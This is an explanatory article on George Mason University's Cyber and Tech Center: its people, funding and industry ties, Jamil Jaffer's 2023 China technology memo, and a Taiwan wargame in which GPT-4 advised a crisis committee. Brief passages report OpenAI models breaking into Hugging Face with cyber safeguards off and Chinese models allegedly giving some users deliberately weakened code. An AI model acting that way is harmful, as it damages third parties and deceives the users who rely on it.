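# The Cyber and Tech Center at George Mason University's National Security Institute and Its Work on AI

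## The Center's origin, people, aims and funding

The Cyber and Tech Center (CTC, or the Center) is the technology program of the National Security Institute (NSI), a policy institute at George Mason University's Antonin Scalia Law School in Arlington, Virginia. NSI teaches national security law, publishes policy papers and holds events for officials and congressional staff. The Center, which formally opened in September 2023, handles NSI's work on artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and other new technologies. It treats AI mostly as a matter of national power, focusing on how the United States can stay ahead of China and what American defense and intelligence agencies can do with the technology.

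### Origins

NSI worked on technology policy before the Center existed. In July 2020 it launched a program called Technology, Innovation, and American National Security, on a day when Congress was holding hearings on the large online platforms (National Security Institute, 2020). A paper by Megan Brown and Andrea Limbago, both now senior fellows of the Center, accompanied the launch. It discussed the "techlash" (the political turn against big technology companies) and its consequences for national security. In 2022 NSI invited senior House staff to a lunch on the effect of antitrust bills and regulation on American innovation, particularly in the long competition with China (National Security Institute, *House Roundtable on the National Security Implications of Antitrust Reform*, 2022). The Center's later statements also link domestic regulation with foreign rivalry.

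The Center began informally in early 2023 with a series of events on what the war in Ukraine had taught about cyber defense. Speakers discussed how the American government and private companies had supported Ukraine in cyberspace and worked together to protect networks at home. The Center formally launched on September 19, 2023. The main guest was Jen Easterly, then director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps defend civilian networks and infrastructure. According to the National Security Institute's *Official Launch* notice, Easterly talked about Chinese cyber operations, the lessons of Ukraine and the risks of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code.

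### Staff, fellows and councils

Jamil N. Jaffer, a lawyer, founded the National Security Institute (NSI) and is its executive director. According to the NSI biography *Jamil N. Jaffer*, he served in George W. Bush's White House and Justice Department, then worked for the Republican chairmen of the House Intelligence and Senate Foreign Relations committees. From 2015 to 2021 he was an executive at IronNet, a cybersecurity company whose co-chief executive was Keith Alexander, a former director of the National Security Agency.

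At the launch, Jessica Jones was NSI's deputy executive director and ran its daily operations. She held that post for seven years and, according to the National Security Institute's *Jessica Jones* page, is now founding director of the Center's student clinic. In April 2026 the National Security Institute (2026) announced a new chief operating officer, Tara McFeely, previously the Republican deputy staff director of the Senate Intelligence Committee. The National Security Institute's *Meet the Team* page lists ten staff members. Only Jones has a Center title, and nobody is listed as the Center's director. The Center looks more like a program that NSI's small staff runs alongside its other work than like a separate organization.

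Most of its expertise comes from fellows. These are outside experts who usually work elsewhere, and what they write under their own names is not the Center's official position. NSI called its experts an "all-volunteer group" in the press release for the launch, the National Security Institute's *NSI’s Cyber and Tech Center Launch Event with Jen Easterly* (2023). The Center advertises more than 100 fellows, and in late November 2026 the National Security Institute's *CTC Fellows* page had about 130 names. Several of these people work directly on AI:

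- Matt Perault is head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.
- Shahzeb Jiwani is a member of technical staff at the AI developer Anthropic.
- Russell Wald is executive director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence.
- Tony Samp leads AI policy at the law firm DLA Piper.
- Klon Kitchen leads the technology practice at Beacon Global Strategies, an advisory firm.
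- Sandra Joyce heads Google's threat intelligence group, which tracks hackers and other adversaries.

A noticeable share of the fellows work for large technology companies, with six listed at Google, five at Microsoft, three at Amazon and two at Meta. The rest come mainly from cybersecurity firms, law firms, investors and think tanks, with a few serving officials and one Senate aide. These counts are approximate because NSI does not keep every entry up to date. One of the two Meta employees, for example, is still listed under "Facebook".

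The Center also has two councils. In July 2024 the National Security Institute (2024) announced the Cyber and Tech Security Council, which brings together chief information security officers (the executives responsible for protecting an organization's systems and data) and other senior security leaders. Its 16 initial members included the security chiefs of LinkedIn, Honeywell, Unilever and the US Department of Justice. The Tech Leaders and Innovators Council followed in October 2024. Of the 13 initial members the National Security Institute (2024) named, eight came from venture capital or other investment firms. Alexander and Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, are also members. Both councils have since grown slightly. Members meet in private and give policymakers off-the-record briefings.

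### Aims

On the Center's web page, the National Security Institute states the mission as promoting American technology leadership and tackling problems in innovation, cybersecurity and emerging technology. The argument for it is brief. Technological leadership brought the United States economic growth through much of the twentieth century and underpinned its security, so the country must keep innovating quickly and must protect its own economic base and that of its allies. Five focus areas follow from this:

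- advancing American innovation, including AI, for economic and national security
- joining government and business in a common cyber defense
- working with allies on trusted technology
- securing American dominance in blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies
- building up the technology workforce

A more recent brochure for the Center, the National Security Institute's *Powering American Innovation*, divides the work into four areas instead. It is undated but mentions the launch of the student clinic in fall 2025. Emerging technology and cyber defense remain. The third area, "innovation-focused" laws and policies, now covers how domestic and foreign regulation affects the American technology industry and the need to build a global order with allies on "democratic digital values". The fourth area, defense modernization, is new. Its heading refers to an "evolving battlespace",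 but the text beneath it is about alliances and collective resilience and does not mention weapons or AI. Workforce training has moved to a separate passage on the Center's plans, and blockchain no longer appears.

The brochure is probably the better guide to current priorities, since the newest publication on the web page dates from April 2024, but it contains little about AI. Its passage on emerging technology gives "artificial computing" as its example, presumably a slip for artificial intelligence, and calls for the United States to stay at the forefront while dealing with both threats and opportunities. It doesn't specify which AI rules the Center would accept or which risks it considers most serious, so readers have to look for those views in the Center's papers and in what its people say elsewhere.

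### How it seeks influence

In its brochure, the Center promises "strong positions" and describes how it gets them to policymakers. Its experts testify before Congress, brief members and their staffs, and comment on draft legislation. The Center also holds public and off-the-record events, writes short papers for busy readers, and has its experts speak to the press.

Testimony is the clearest public record, and the National Security Institute's *Congressional Testimony* page lists several appearances on AI. Kitchen spoke to a House Armed Services panel about AI on the battlefield in July 2023. A year later, Jaffer addressed the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, on the use of AI in counterterrorism. Alperovitch appeared in April 2026 at a House hearing on Chinese efforts to steal American AI technology.

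But the page is a poor measure of the Center's own reach. Its entries go back to 2010 and include hearings on gun violence and Supreme Court ethics. Many of the witnesses also have employers with their own interests. In *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, Joyce (2026) addressed House subcommittees as a vice president of Google at a June 2026 hearing on frontier AI models and cybersecurity. Such appearances are good evidence that the Center's network has access to Congress, but weaker evidence that Congress is hearing the Center's views.

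Of the eight items that the National Security Institute lists under publications and commentary on the Center's page, three are from NSI or its online outlet, The SCIF. The other five are fellows' articles and interviews published elsewhere and a news story that quotes a fellow. The private briefings leave no public record, so outsiders cannot tell what the councils recommend or whether anyone follows their advice.

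The podcasts reach a wider audience. In the summer of 2023, NSI's main podcast, Fault Lines, ran an eleven-episode series on AI called *Breaking Barriers*. Stephen Wolfram, the founder of Wolfram Research, explained the basics over two episodes. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, discussed AI-driven disinformation, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus spoke on ethics and the private sector. The other seven guests had mostly worked in defense, intelligence or Congress. One of them, Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security advisor, assessed China's AI capabilities. Another, Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, considered whether AI was on balance a threat or an opportunity for the Defense Department. A later series, CTRL+F, pairs a technical expert with an investor in each episode.

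### The Cybersecurity + AI Clinic

The Center also set up an education program in 2024. The National Security Institute's *NSI CTC Tech Education, AI & Cybersecurity Hub (TEACH)* page describes the program as a clinic, a fellowship for young adults and an internship. The clinic is the most developed of the three and works like a law school's free legal clinic, with students helping organizations that cannot afford professional advice under the supervision of experienced practitioners. The Center runs the clinic jointly with the Howard University School of Business.

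The course lasts two semesters, each worth three credits. According to the National Security Institute's *NSI CTC TEACH Cybersecurity + AI Clinic* page, students spend the fall in the classroom learning about cyber threats, data privacy, risk management, ethical hacking and what to do after a breach. The course covers AI as a cybersecurity tool, for example for detecting threats or automating routine defenses. In the spring, students work for a client, assess its cyber risks and recommend affordable ways to reduce them.

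The first class started in fall 2025. George Mason University's *From the Classroom to the Community* reports that it had 14 students, eight of them law students from George Mason and six Howard undergraduates with backgrounds in computer science and mechanical engineering. Applicants need no cybersecurity experience, and every participant receives a stipend. Kathryn Ciano Mauler, a product lawyer at Google and a fellow of the Center, taught the class with Ali Jessani of the law firm WilmerHale.

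Groups of three or four students each worked with one of four clients: the Arlington Free Clinic, the Washington charity Bread for the City, the Center for Child and Family Advocacy in Arlington, and a charter school, Digital Pioneer Academy. Their work includes reviewing or drafting AI-use policies, which typically tell staff which AI tools they may use, what information they must keep out of them, and when a person has to check the output. Keeping information out of AI tools matters a great deal for a health clinic or a child advocacy center, whose files hold sensitive personal details. George Mason University lists AI-use policies among the services offered but does not describe any that the students wrote, so the effect on the clients is unknown.

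### Money and industry ties

The Center's best-documented funding is for the clinic. In June 2024 the National Security Institute (2024) announced that Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, would give $1 million to George Mason and Howard as part of a $25 million program for university cybersecurity clinics. Google added volunteer mentors, security keys and scholarships for its own cybersecurity certificate. The grant runs for seven years, or about $143,000 a year for the two universities together if spread evenly. Jones's biography also lists the Tides Foundation, a public charity, as a source of the gift, but does not give each donor's share.

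NSI discloses little about the rest of its income. Donors give through the Foundation for Scalia Law, and NSI's *Give a Donation* page refers only to support from individuals, foundations, corporations and other partners. NSI's *Donations Policy* displays the logos of some supporters, including Meta and two technology trade associations, SIIA and TechNet, but gives no amounts, dates or purposes. It also doesn't include the share of NSI's budget that comes from companies or how much of any gift goes to the Center. There is little or no independent reporting on NSI's funding.

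Under the same policy, however, NSI will refuse any gift that would give the donor "any measure of influence whatsoever" over its policy positions, and it states that corporate donations do not fund new research. The Google grant fits the rule on research because it pays for teaching. But the founder, Jaffer, has the final word on gifts that might cause controversy. He first consults, where appropriate, the law school's dean, a committee of the advisory board and NSI's executive director, a post he also holds.

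Jaffer also works in investment. He has been a venture partner since 2023 at Paladin Capital Group, which invests in cybersecurity and in "dual-use" technologies with both civilian and military applications. Paladin's *Jamil Jaffer* page also gives his title as chief strategy officer, and his George Mason University résumé, *Jamil N. Jaffer*, says he helps the firm identify and lead investments. He sits on the boards of two startups, RangeForce (cybersecurity training) and Tozny (digital identity), and advises Beacon Global Strategies, where Kitchen works.

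Paladin Capital Group has other ties to the Center and NSI. Its founder, Michael Steed, is a member of the Tech Leaders and Innovators Council. Its Strategic Advisory Group includes Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral and distinguished fellow of the Center; Richard Ledgett, a former intelligence official listed on the fellows page; and two members of NSI's advisory board.

NSI and Paladin publish these roles, and such overlaps are common in Washington, where people who know a technology well have often worked for the companies that sell it. There is no public evidence that a donor or investor shaped any particular paper, and a tie alone does not show it, but these ties give readers a reason to look for the argument behind a recommendation, especially one that would favor the kinds of companies that Paladin funds or that employ the fellows.

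### Language models and wargames

The Center's most substantial paper on AI policy is a 2023 memo on technological competition with China. The Center's own research on AI consists mainly of two wargames, one in which GPT-4 advised the players during a crisis over Taiwan and one in which a language model played Russia in the Arctic.

A large language model is an AI system trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. The user types a request, called a prompt, and the model builds its reply piece by piece. At many points several continuations are plausible, and the software usually chooses among them partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. The prompt's wording and the background information in it also strongly affect the reply. An off-the-shelf model is a commercial product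 that people use without further training for their task. In a wargame, such a model has only its general training and the information that organizers or players give it.

A wargame is a structured simulation of a conflict. Players take the parts of governments or commanders, read a scenario and decide what to do. The organizers work out the consequences, and the next turn begins from there. They may also introduce an inject, a piece of new information such as a report that a ship has sunk, to see how the players respond. They often watch for escalation, a move that raises the intensity or the stakes of the conflict.

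The Blue Team plays one's own side and the Red Team plays the adversary. A good Red Team acts on the adversary's aims, fears and habits, even when these seem unreasonable to Blue. (AI companies use "red-teaming" differently, to mean attacking their own systems to find weaknesses.) A language model can be used on either side. When it advises Blue, people still make the decisions and can ignore its advice. A model playing Red chooses the adversary's moves itself, so if it misrepresents the adversary, the error affects everything Blue has to respond to.

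Organizers often run a scenario only once or a few times, with a small group of people. That is enough to reveal options and misunderstandings nobody had thought of, but far too little to estimate how likely a war is or how often a model would give bad advice.

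## The 2023 memo on technological competition with China

On July 27, 2023, two months before the Center formally opened, NSI published Jaffer's *Addressing the National Security Threat of Chinese Technological Innovation*. The memo has eleven pages of text and covers several technologies, including AI. Jaffer expects China to be the defining national security challenge of the next decade or two and thinks technology will be at the core of the contest. He advises Washington to help American companies do more research and to avoid new rules that would hold back the largest of them.

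The memo is part of an NSI series, but its recommendations appear under the heading "Author's Views and Recommendations", so they are Jaffer's own. They still matter for understanding the Center because he was executive director of both NSI and the Center, according to *National Security Challenges*, his written statement to the Senate Banking Committee (Jaffer, 2024).

### China's methods and America's advantage

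China's government plans its technology sector centrally. Its Made in China 2025 program, launched in 2015, aims for major breakthroughs by 2035 and leadership in advanced manufacturing by 2049, and its priorities include AI, robotics and high-performance computing. State subsidies and cheap loans, which Jaffer puts at well over a trillion dollars, help Chinese companies compete with foreign ones, and the state takes board seats to steer them. Jaffer lists eight ways China acquires foreign technology, including theft, forced technology transfer, compulsory joint ventures, partnerships with American universities and the purchase of American companies, sometimes out of bankruptcy. He thinks China has now moved past copying and is building its own inventions on the technology it acquired.

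Jaffer sees private research as America's advantage. Companies fund 70% of all research and development in the United States, and seven of the ten largest spenders, including the top five, are technology companies. He credits this spending, along with a permissive legal environment, plentiful venture capital and a skilled workforce, for American leadership in computing and much of the country's military strength. He also sees a role for government, mainly in basic science, where any commercial use is too distant to attract investors. He wants Congress to fully fund the research programs it authorized in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. His endnotes cite a Brookings Institution estimate that research agencies were nearly $3 billion short in 2023.

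For private companies, Jaffer proposes tax breaks and other economic incentives in five areas:

- high-performance computing and quantum technology
- AI and machine learning, including generative AI and ways to improve the "trust, safety, and security" of AI systems
- the most advanced semiconductors, designed and made in the United States and allied countries, for AI and other critical uses
- production and processing of critical minerals in the same countries
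- cybersecurity and the protection of intellectual property

Some of these are close to Jaffer's own business roles, which include advising the cobalt producer U.S. Strategic Metals, according to his National Security Institute biography.

The second and third items mention AI by name, but the first also matters for AI because developers need enormous computing power to train large models. Jaffer wants further incentives for computing infrastructure, the data centers and networks that deliver cloud services and AI to users. He worries that Huawei and other Chinese suppliers could otherwise replace American companies as the main providers to the rest of the world. He wants the government to subsidize both AI safety and more capable AI, but he gives no amounts and does not suggest how to divide the money between them.

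### The case against antitrust bills

Jaffer's most detailed objections to regulation concern antitrust, the law against abuse of market power. One Senate bill introduced in 2021, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, would have stopped the largest online platforms from favoring their own products over those of businesses that depend on them. Another Senate bill from that year, the Open App Markets Act, would have made Apple and Google allow other app stores on their phones.

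Jaffer considers both unnecessary because existing law already allows the government to act when a company uses its market power to undermine competition. Courts generally apply a consumer welfare standard, which asks whether the conduct hurts consumers, such as through higher prices or worse products, and does not penalize size as such. He argues that a law written for a handful of companies would lead founders and investors to expect punishment for success. It could also create a security problem if it forced American companies to give foreign competitors deep access to their hardware and software. The law would target the companies he thinks are best able to compete with China's state-backed champions.

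Jaffer uses Europe as a cautionary example. The European Union had recently passed the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms treat other businesses, and the Digital Services Act, which deals with illegal content and other online harms. Some Americans thought the United States was falling behind, but Jaffer says this is a good thing because the American economy has grown faster and produced more of the world's innovative companies. He believes European politicians are mostly targeting American firms, and his endnotes quote a German member of the European Parliament who called five of them the "biggest problems" for competition policy.

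The comparison with Europe is weak support for the argument. Jaffer says the American lead goes back at least five decades, so the two European laws, which date from 2022, cannot have caused it. A longer European habit of heavy regulation might have, but he also credits American success to venture capital and skilled workers, and the comparison cannot separate these causes. He also writes that European policy leaves Chinese competitors "untouched", but about six weeks after the memo came out, the European Commission named ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, as one of the first six companies subject to the Digital Markets Act.

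### AI regulation

A shorter passage of the memo covers AI. In mid-2023, the European Parliament was moving toward broad AI rules, and senators were attending briefings on the subject. Jaffer wanted Congress to go slowly. He thought it should identify possible problems, ask whether they call for regulation, and give priority to voluntary frameworks developed by industry. Binding rules would come later and build on those frameworks. If Congress did act, he suggested starting with safe harbors, which legally protect companies that follow accepted practices.

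Jaffer's test for regulation is whether there is a legitimate concern, such as a "demonstrable market failure". This may allow more regulation than it first appears to. Economists speak of a market failure when, for example, a product harms people who neither make nor buy it, because the maker does not bear the full cost and has too little reason to be careful. An AI model that helped a criminal shut down a hospital's network would fit this description. Jaffer does not address the problem of demonstrating such a failure before it does serious harm. Regulators can often measure pollution before they act on it, but they might not have proof of the worst AI risks until an accident happens.

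Jaffer dismisses the most serious warnings about AI, writing that some claims about its dangers are so "overwrought and lacking in substance" that they undermine their own credibility. His endnote cites the May 2023 statement in which the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and many others called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. He offers no argument against the statement and turns to what AI could do for workers and inventors. Those benefits may well be large, but they have little bearing on how likely a catastrophe is.

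The press release from the National Security Institute (2023) is blunter than the memo. The release recommends avoiding significant new regulation in fields such as AI and quantum computing, and leaves out Jaffer's steps toward eventual rules. It is also the clearest sign that NSI as an institution supported the recommendations.

### Allies, investment and workers

The pandemic showed the United States and its allies how much they depended on China for critical supplies. Jaffer thinks no country can fix this alone, so he wants allies to share the work of processing minerals, making chips and producing finished goods, and to protect the technology involved. He sees European digital regulation as an obstacle to this cooperation. Because it was too late to stop the two European laws, he wants Washington to press the EU to apply them with restraint.

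Jaffer is much more willing to restrict American investment in China. US investors took part in nearly a fifth of investment deals in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021, and he wants Congress to limit such investment by statute in AI, chips, quantum computing and other critical industries. He would loosen immigration rules, because foreign students often earn advanced degrees in the United States and then have to leave. He recommends considering at least 50% more H-1B visas (the main visa for skilled workers) and a new visa for startup founders. He also supports domestic subsidies, and his skepticism of government intervention is limited to rules on how American technology companies do business.

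### Does regulating large companies help China?

Jaffer had good evidence in 2023 that China was a serious rival, and there is more now, though whether regulating large American companies would help China is a separate question. In his 2024 testimony, he cites the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which tracked 44 technologies and found China leading in 37. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures place it within one generation of the best American models.

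The antitrust bills would help China only if they reduced research at the companies they cover, other American companies failed to make up the loss, and Chinese companies gained from it. Jaffer does not estimate any of these effects. The 70% figure is good evidence that private research matters, but it covers all American business, including drugmakers and carmakers, so it provides little evidence of how a rule on app stores would affect that research. Apart from the bills themselves, the endnotes to his antitrust passage cite three opinion pieces, two of which he co-wrote.

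Supporters of stronger competition law think it can help innovation and security. A company that controls an app store or a search engine can hold back a newcomer with a better product, and that newcomer may have technology the country needs. A dominant company also has less reason to take risks when its customers have nowhere else to go. A government that buys from very few suppliers is vulnerable if one of them suffers a serious breach.

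Jaffer answers that existing law can handle real abuses. Much depends on whether it can do so quickly enough, since an antitrust case can take years and a small rival may not survive that long. He gives no examples of existing law working in time. His concern about forced access to hardware and software is more concrete, and anyone drafting such a bill would have to address it. But that concern supports careful drafting as much as it supports having no bill.

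The antitrust argument also applies only partly to the AI safety laws that states have passed since. Such laws often single out the largest developers, which Jaffer would probably dislike, but they aim to prevent dangerous failures rather than open up markets, so he could not answer them by saying that existing competition law is good enough. His objection would have to rest on the preference for voluntary frameworks in the shorter passage about AI.

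### From the memo to the 2024 testimony

Jaffer testified to the Senate Banking Committee on January 18, 2024, in a personal capacity rather than for NSI or the Center. Much of his testimony comes from the memo, some of it word for word. The memo's five areas for incentives became seven in the testimony, with separate entries for quantum technology and for cloud and edge computing, "particularly for the warfighter". Jaffer also added the EU's AI Act to the European laws he objects to. He cited the same two antitrust bills, but now described their targets as leading companies "in the AI space".

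His position on investment in China changed more. In August 2023, President Biden had issued an executive order that began the process of restricting some of it. In his testimony, Jaffer preferred to start with voluntary restraint by investors, followed if necessary by tax incentives. He warned that investors forced to act against their financial interests would look for ways around the rules. He still accepted that the government might have to ban some investments in critical industries, including AI, provided the rules were clear. This position is more consistent with his view of domestic regulation, but his own evidence counts against relying on voluntary restraint, because the investors behind nearly a fifth of Chinese AI deals had been free to hold back and still invested.

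### Positions in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, Jaffer submitted written testimony to a Senate Commerce subcommittee, again in a personal capacity. In the testimony, *Signal Under Siege*, Jaffer (2025) described how Chinese state hackers had used Claude Code, a programming tool from the American company Anthropic, to launch partly autonomous attacks on nearly three dozen governments and private organizations. He also cited a US intelligence assessment that China's military probably plans to use language models to create fake news and imitate people. He warned that China could use AI to exploit the data it has stolen or collected on Americans, including security clearance files and health records.

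The Claude Code attacks complicate the memo's argument because China's hackers could use an American product to carry them out, so China did not need to match American innovation. The safeguards that American companies put on their models therefore also affect the competition, and a company racing to release its next model may have less time to work on them.

In January 2025, NSI published a paper on intelligence by David Gauthier, which proposes a separate agency for open-source intelligence, the kind analysts gather from public information. In March, it published another paper on intelligence, Amy Mitchell's *Data as a Weapon*. NSI lists both under their authors' names as law and policy papers, and neither title mentions AI.

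Chip exports have since become a harder test of Jaffer's position. In January 2026 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 AI chips to China in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. The chips are significantly better than those China can get domestically, according to *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) from the Washington think tank CNAS. *Export Controls*, from the think tank CSIS, argues against relying on controls, on the grounds that they led China to speed up its drive for self-sufficiency in chips.

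The memo can support either side of the H200 decision. Jaffer counts the earlier limits on selling chip technology to China among the useful steps Washington had taken. But he also wants American companies to supply the world's AI computing and to have plenty of money for research, and sales to China would bring in some of that money. Neither he nor the Center appears to have taken a public position on the decision.

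Chinese open-weight models raise a similar problem. Their developers publish the weights, or numerical parameters, so that anyone can download and run the models, and many American companies do. Just Security reported that 179 AI companies signed a letter against restrictions the administration was considering in 2026, and that OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined. CNAS (2026) opposed both banning the models and ignoring their risks. Restrictions would serve Jaffer's wish to be independent of Chinese technology, but they would also constrain American companies, which he is reluctant to do.

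Jaffer discussed these models in a 2026 podcast episode from the Center for the National Interest, *The Cost of Second Place in the AI Race (w/ Jamil Jaffer)*. The publisher's description emphasizes censorship in Chinese models, reports that some of them may give certain users deliberately weakened code, and the difficulty of regulating a technology that changes faster than the law. The description is only a rough guide to Jaffer's own views.

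### Dangers from AI systems themselves

Jaffer is mainly concerned with what a rival could do with AI. He pays much less attention to the possibility that an AI system might cause harm nobody intended. The memo proposes incentives for safety research, and Jaffer writes in its conclusion that trust, safety and security should be "at the core" of AI development. But he does not discuss how a developer would find out whether a model behaves as intended, or what should happen if it does not.

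Jaffer discussed one such incident on the podcast, a break-in at Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. According to an editor's note from the Center for the National Interest, OpenAI attributed the break-in after the recording to its own models, which had been running with their cyber safeguards off for an internal evaluation.

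## The Taiwan Strait wargame with GPT-4 as crisis adviser

In December 2023 the Center and the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, ran a wargame on the university's Arlington campus. Two American crisis committees faced the same confrontation with China. Nine people, mostly former officials, sat on one committee, and OpenAI's GPT-4 played all nine members of the other. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, May 2024) reported that the people were consistently more aggressive than the model, and that China backed down against the people but attacked when it faced GPT-4.

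### How the game worked

The scenario came from the wargaming program at Stanford's Hoover Institution, whose director, Jacquelyn Schneider, is credited with the original. NSI staff added injects, prompts and questionnaires to compare the two committees. The game is set in 2026. China has been flying more aircraft near Taiwan, the United States has sent the island more weapons, and both countries have moved carrier groups into the area. Then an American destroyer, the USS Barry, breaks down near the strait. Chinese coast guard ships surround it and drive off an American helicopter with small-arms fire.

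Each committee represented the Deputies Committee of the National Security Council, where second-ranking officials prepare decisions for the cabinet and the president. The human players, listed on the National Security Institute's *AI vs. Human Decision-Making* page, included a former ambassador to the African Union and a former Pentagon official responsible for East Asia. Jaffer played the deputy national security advisor, who had to settle disagreements and state the group's recommendation. GPT-4 received the scenario, the instructions and the nine job titles, but no further training and no information about the human players.

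NSI staff played China and had instructions to answer each committee separately. There were three turns of about 40 minutes, roughly 30 for discussion and 10 for questionnaires. Halfway through the second and third turns, both committees received the same injects. The questionnaires asked players to rank seven goals:

- protect US service members and assets
- protect access to the Taiwan Strait
- protect Taiwan
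- resolve the crisis peacefully
- prevent a wider conflict and escalation
- deter further Chinese aggression
- roll back China's ability to threaten the strait and the region

Each committee also chose from a menu of about 20 responses, ranging from diplomacy and sanctions to cyberattacks and tactical or strategic nuclear strikes. The organizers assumed that the president accepted every recommendation and that the government carried it out faithfully. This meant nobody could reject or improve GPT-4's advice, which is not how most people imagine using such a system.

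### The three turns

In the first turn, the human committee ordered the carrier group to reach the Barry and allowed it to use lethal force if nothing milder worked. The committee announced that all economic and military options were open if China broke international law. GPT-4's instructions to the same commander were to act only defensively and keep communication open with the Chinese side. Its recommendations also included high-level talks and plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid.

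China then demanded that the Americans leave and moved ships to block trade routes to Tokyo and Manila. The Barry was under way again, but cyberattacks had cut off Taiwan's internet, and an inject confirmed that China was responsible. The human players refused to leave. They threatened to put commercial ships under the American flag and escort them through the strait, an idea they took from their memory of the "Tanker War" with Iran in the 1980s. They also ordered a covert cyber operation to stop China from jamming communications. GPT-4 concentrated on strengthening Taiwan's cyber defenses and countering the jamming. It used sanctions before the human players did, but only against Chinese military commanders, and it added limited trade restrictions.

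In the third turn, China cut off $145 billion in electronics exports to the United States, and a laser disabled an American surveillance satellite in an attack nobody claimed. Chinese army units gathered across from Kinmen and Matsu, small islands that Taiwan holds just off the Chinese mainland. The human players responded with sanctions on whole sectors of China's economy and on Xi Jinping himself. They planned to begin naval escorts as soon as feasible if China kept blocking the strait, and they warned that an attack on American forces, including satellites, would be an act of war. GPT-4 recommended condemning China in international forums, finding other suppliers of electronics, and looking into legal action over satellite debris.

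On Kinmen and Matsu, however, GPT-4 was arguably firmer than the human committee. It raised military readiness and prepared a rapid response in case China escalated. The committee promised to defend Taiwan's main island but decided that the two smaller islands were indefensible and did not authorize force to protect them.

Against the people, China pulled its forces back from the islands and restored contact between defense officials. Against GPT-4, it seized the islands and kept up its blockade in preparation for an invasion of Taiwan. The report's summary and the press release, the National Security Institute's *NSI Cyber and Tech Center Publishes New Report on Findings* (2024), describe this as a decision to invade Taiwan. That overstates the result because, although the islands are Taiwanese territory, the game ended before any attack on the main island.

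### GPT-4's strengths and failures as an adviser

GPT-4 was most useful for suggesting a range of things the human players had not considered, including humanitarian preparations for Taiwan, a campaign to keep public support at home and abroad, and a response to Chinese propaganda. In the debriefs, the players said they would probably have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if an assistant or an AI tool had raised them. This finding is fairly solid because it doesn't depend on how anyone played China. But the suggestions were general, and reading a long list takes time from a committee that has only 30 minutes. Jaffer and Jones propose a good test of the net benefit, a game between two human committees, only one of which has an AI assistant.

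GPT-4 also left questions unanswered. In the first turn it ranked goals for only four of the nine deputies and gave no preliminary recommendation for any of them. In the second it gave no rankings or recommendations at all, and in the third the staff forgot to ask. A limit on reply length may have caused GPT-4's omissions. The staff chose not to repeat the questions, for the sake of realism, though an official who got an incomplete answer in a real crisis would surely ask again. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these lapses are weak evidence about newer ones.

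The people and GPT-4 also ranked their goals differently. Once the Barry was safe, the people moved the safety of service members sharply down their list and gave priority to access and a peaceful end to the crisis. GPT-4 kept service members first throughout. Jaffer and Jones ask whether a model can adjust its strategy in a changing crisis without being prompted. The question is reasonable, but the evidence is limited because GPT-4 skipped so much of the questionnaire. Its ranking also wasn't obviously wrong, since thousands of American sailors were still close to Chinese forces.

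### Did firmness deter China?

According to the after-action review, the games ended differently because the China players thought the human committee was more serious and more willing to fight than GPT-4. By the time GPT-4 raised readiness near the islands, they had already made up their minds about it. There is little reason to doubt that those players saw it this way, but it is much less certain that Beijing would.

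The China team was supposed to treat the two games separately, but the account of play gives the same Chinese moves against both committees until the very end, so the difference in outcome comes from a single decision. The human committee's early threats did not stop China from blocking trade, imposing an embargo or, apparently, attacking a satellite. If firmness worked, it worked only on the last move. The game ended with China's retreat, so it did not test what would happen if American escorts met a blockade that held.

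The setting may also have favored the human committee. Jaffer and Jones concede that the China players were Americans who may have assumed that Chinese leaders think as they do, and that these players were not fully separated from the human committee and its conversations. People arguing in a room can convey resolve in a way that a typed list of recommendations cannot. The China players also worked for NSI, and Jaffer, its executive director, led the committee whose resolve they had to judge. Jaffer and Jones disclose this role in the report's appendix but do not discuss it as a limitation.

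They acknowledge other limitations, including the simple two-country scenario, the use of a single model, the lack of a robust control, GPT-4's generic roles and the sensitivity of models to the wording of prompts. They also note that they never asked GPT-4 for detailed reasons. They call the game an initial one and recommend many more, but they do not name the single run as a weakness. It is probably the biggest weakness, because the same people might have played China differently on another day.

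### Larger studies from 2024

In the press release, Jaffer said NSI believed the game was the first full-scale one of its kind. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), which Schneider co-wrote, reported a much larger comparison the same year. It used a related scenario with an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the second of the game's two moves, an American AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. An early set of 107 experts grew to 214, in 48 teams. The researchers gave the same game to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and ran 80 simulated games for each configuration.

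People and models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions, and GPT-4 chose ten of them as often as the experts did. In the first move, the models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets. Human teams that began with de-escalation turned aggressive after the misfire 65% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4. GPT-4's shift toward military readiness in the third turn of the Center's game may have been less odd than it looked.

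Jaffer and Jones suspected that GPT-4 might have played differently if it had known the human players' backgrounds. Lamparth and colleagues found that backgrounds made no significant difference, even when they described every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath. But when they had GPT-4 write out a discussion among the players before deciding, its choices became more aggressive and closer to those of the human teams. The AI committee in the Taiwan game might therefore have been more aggressive if its nine deputies had argued with each other, although the simulated players in the Lamparth study rarely disagreed.

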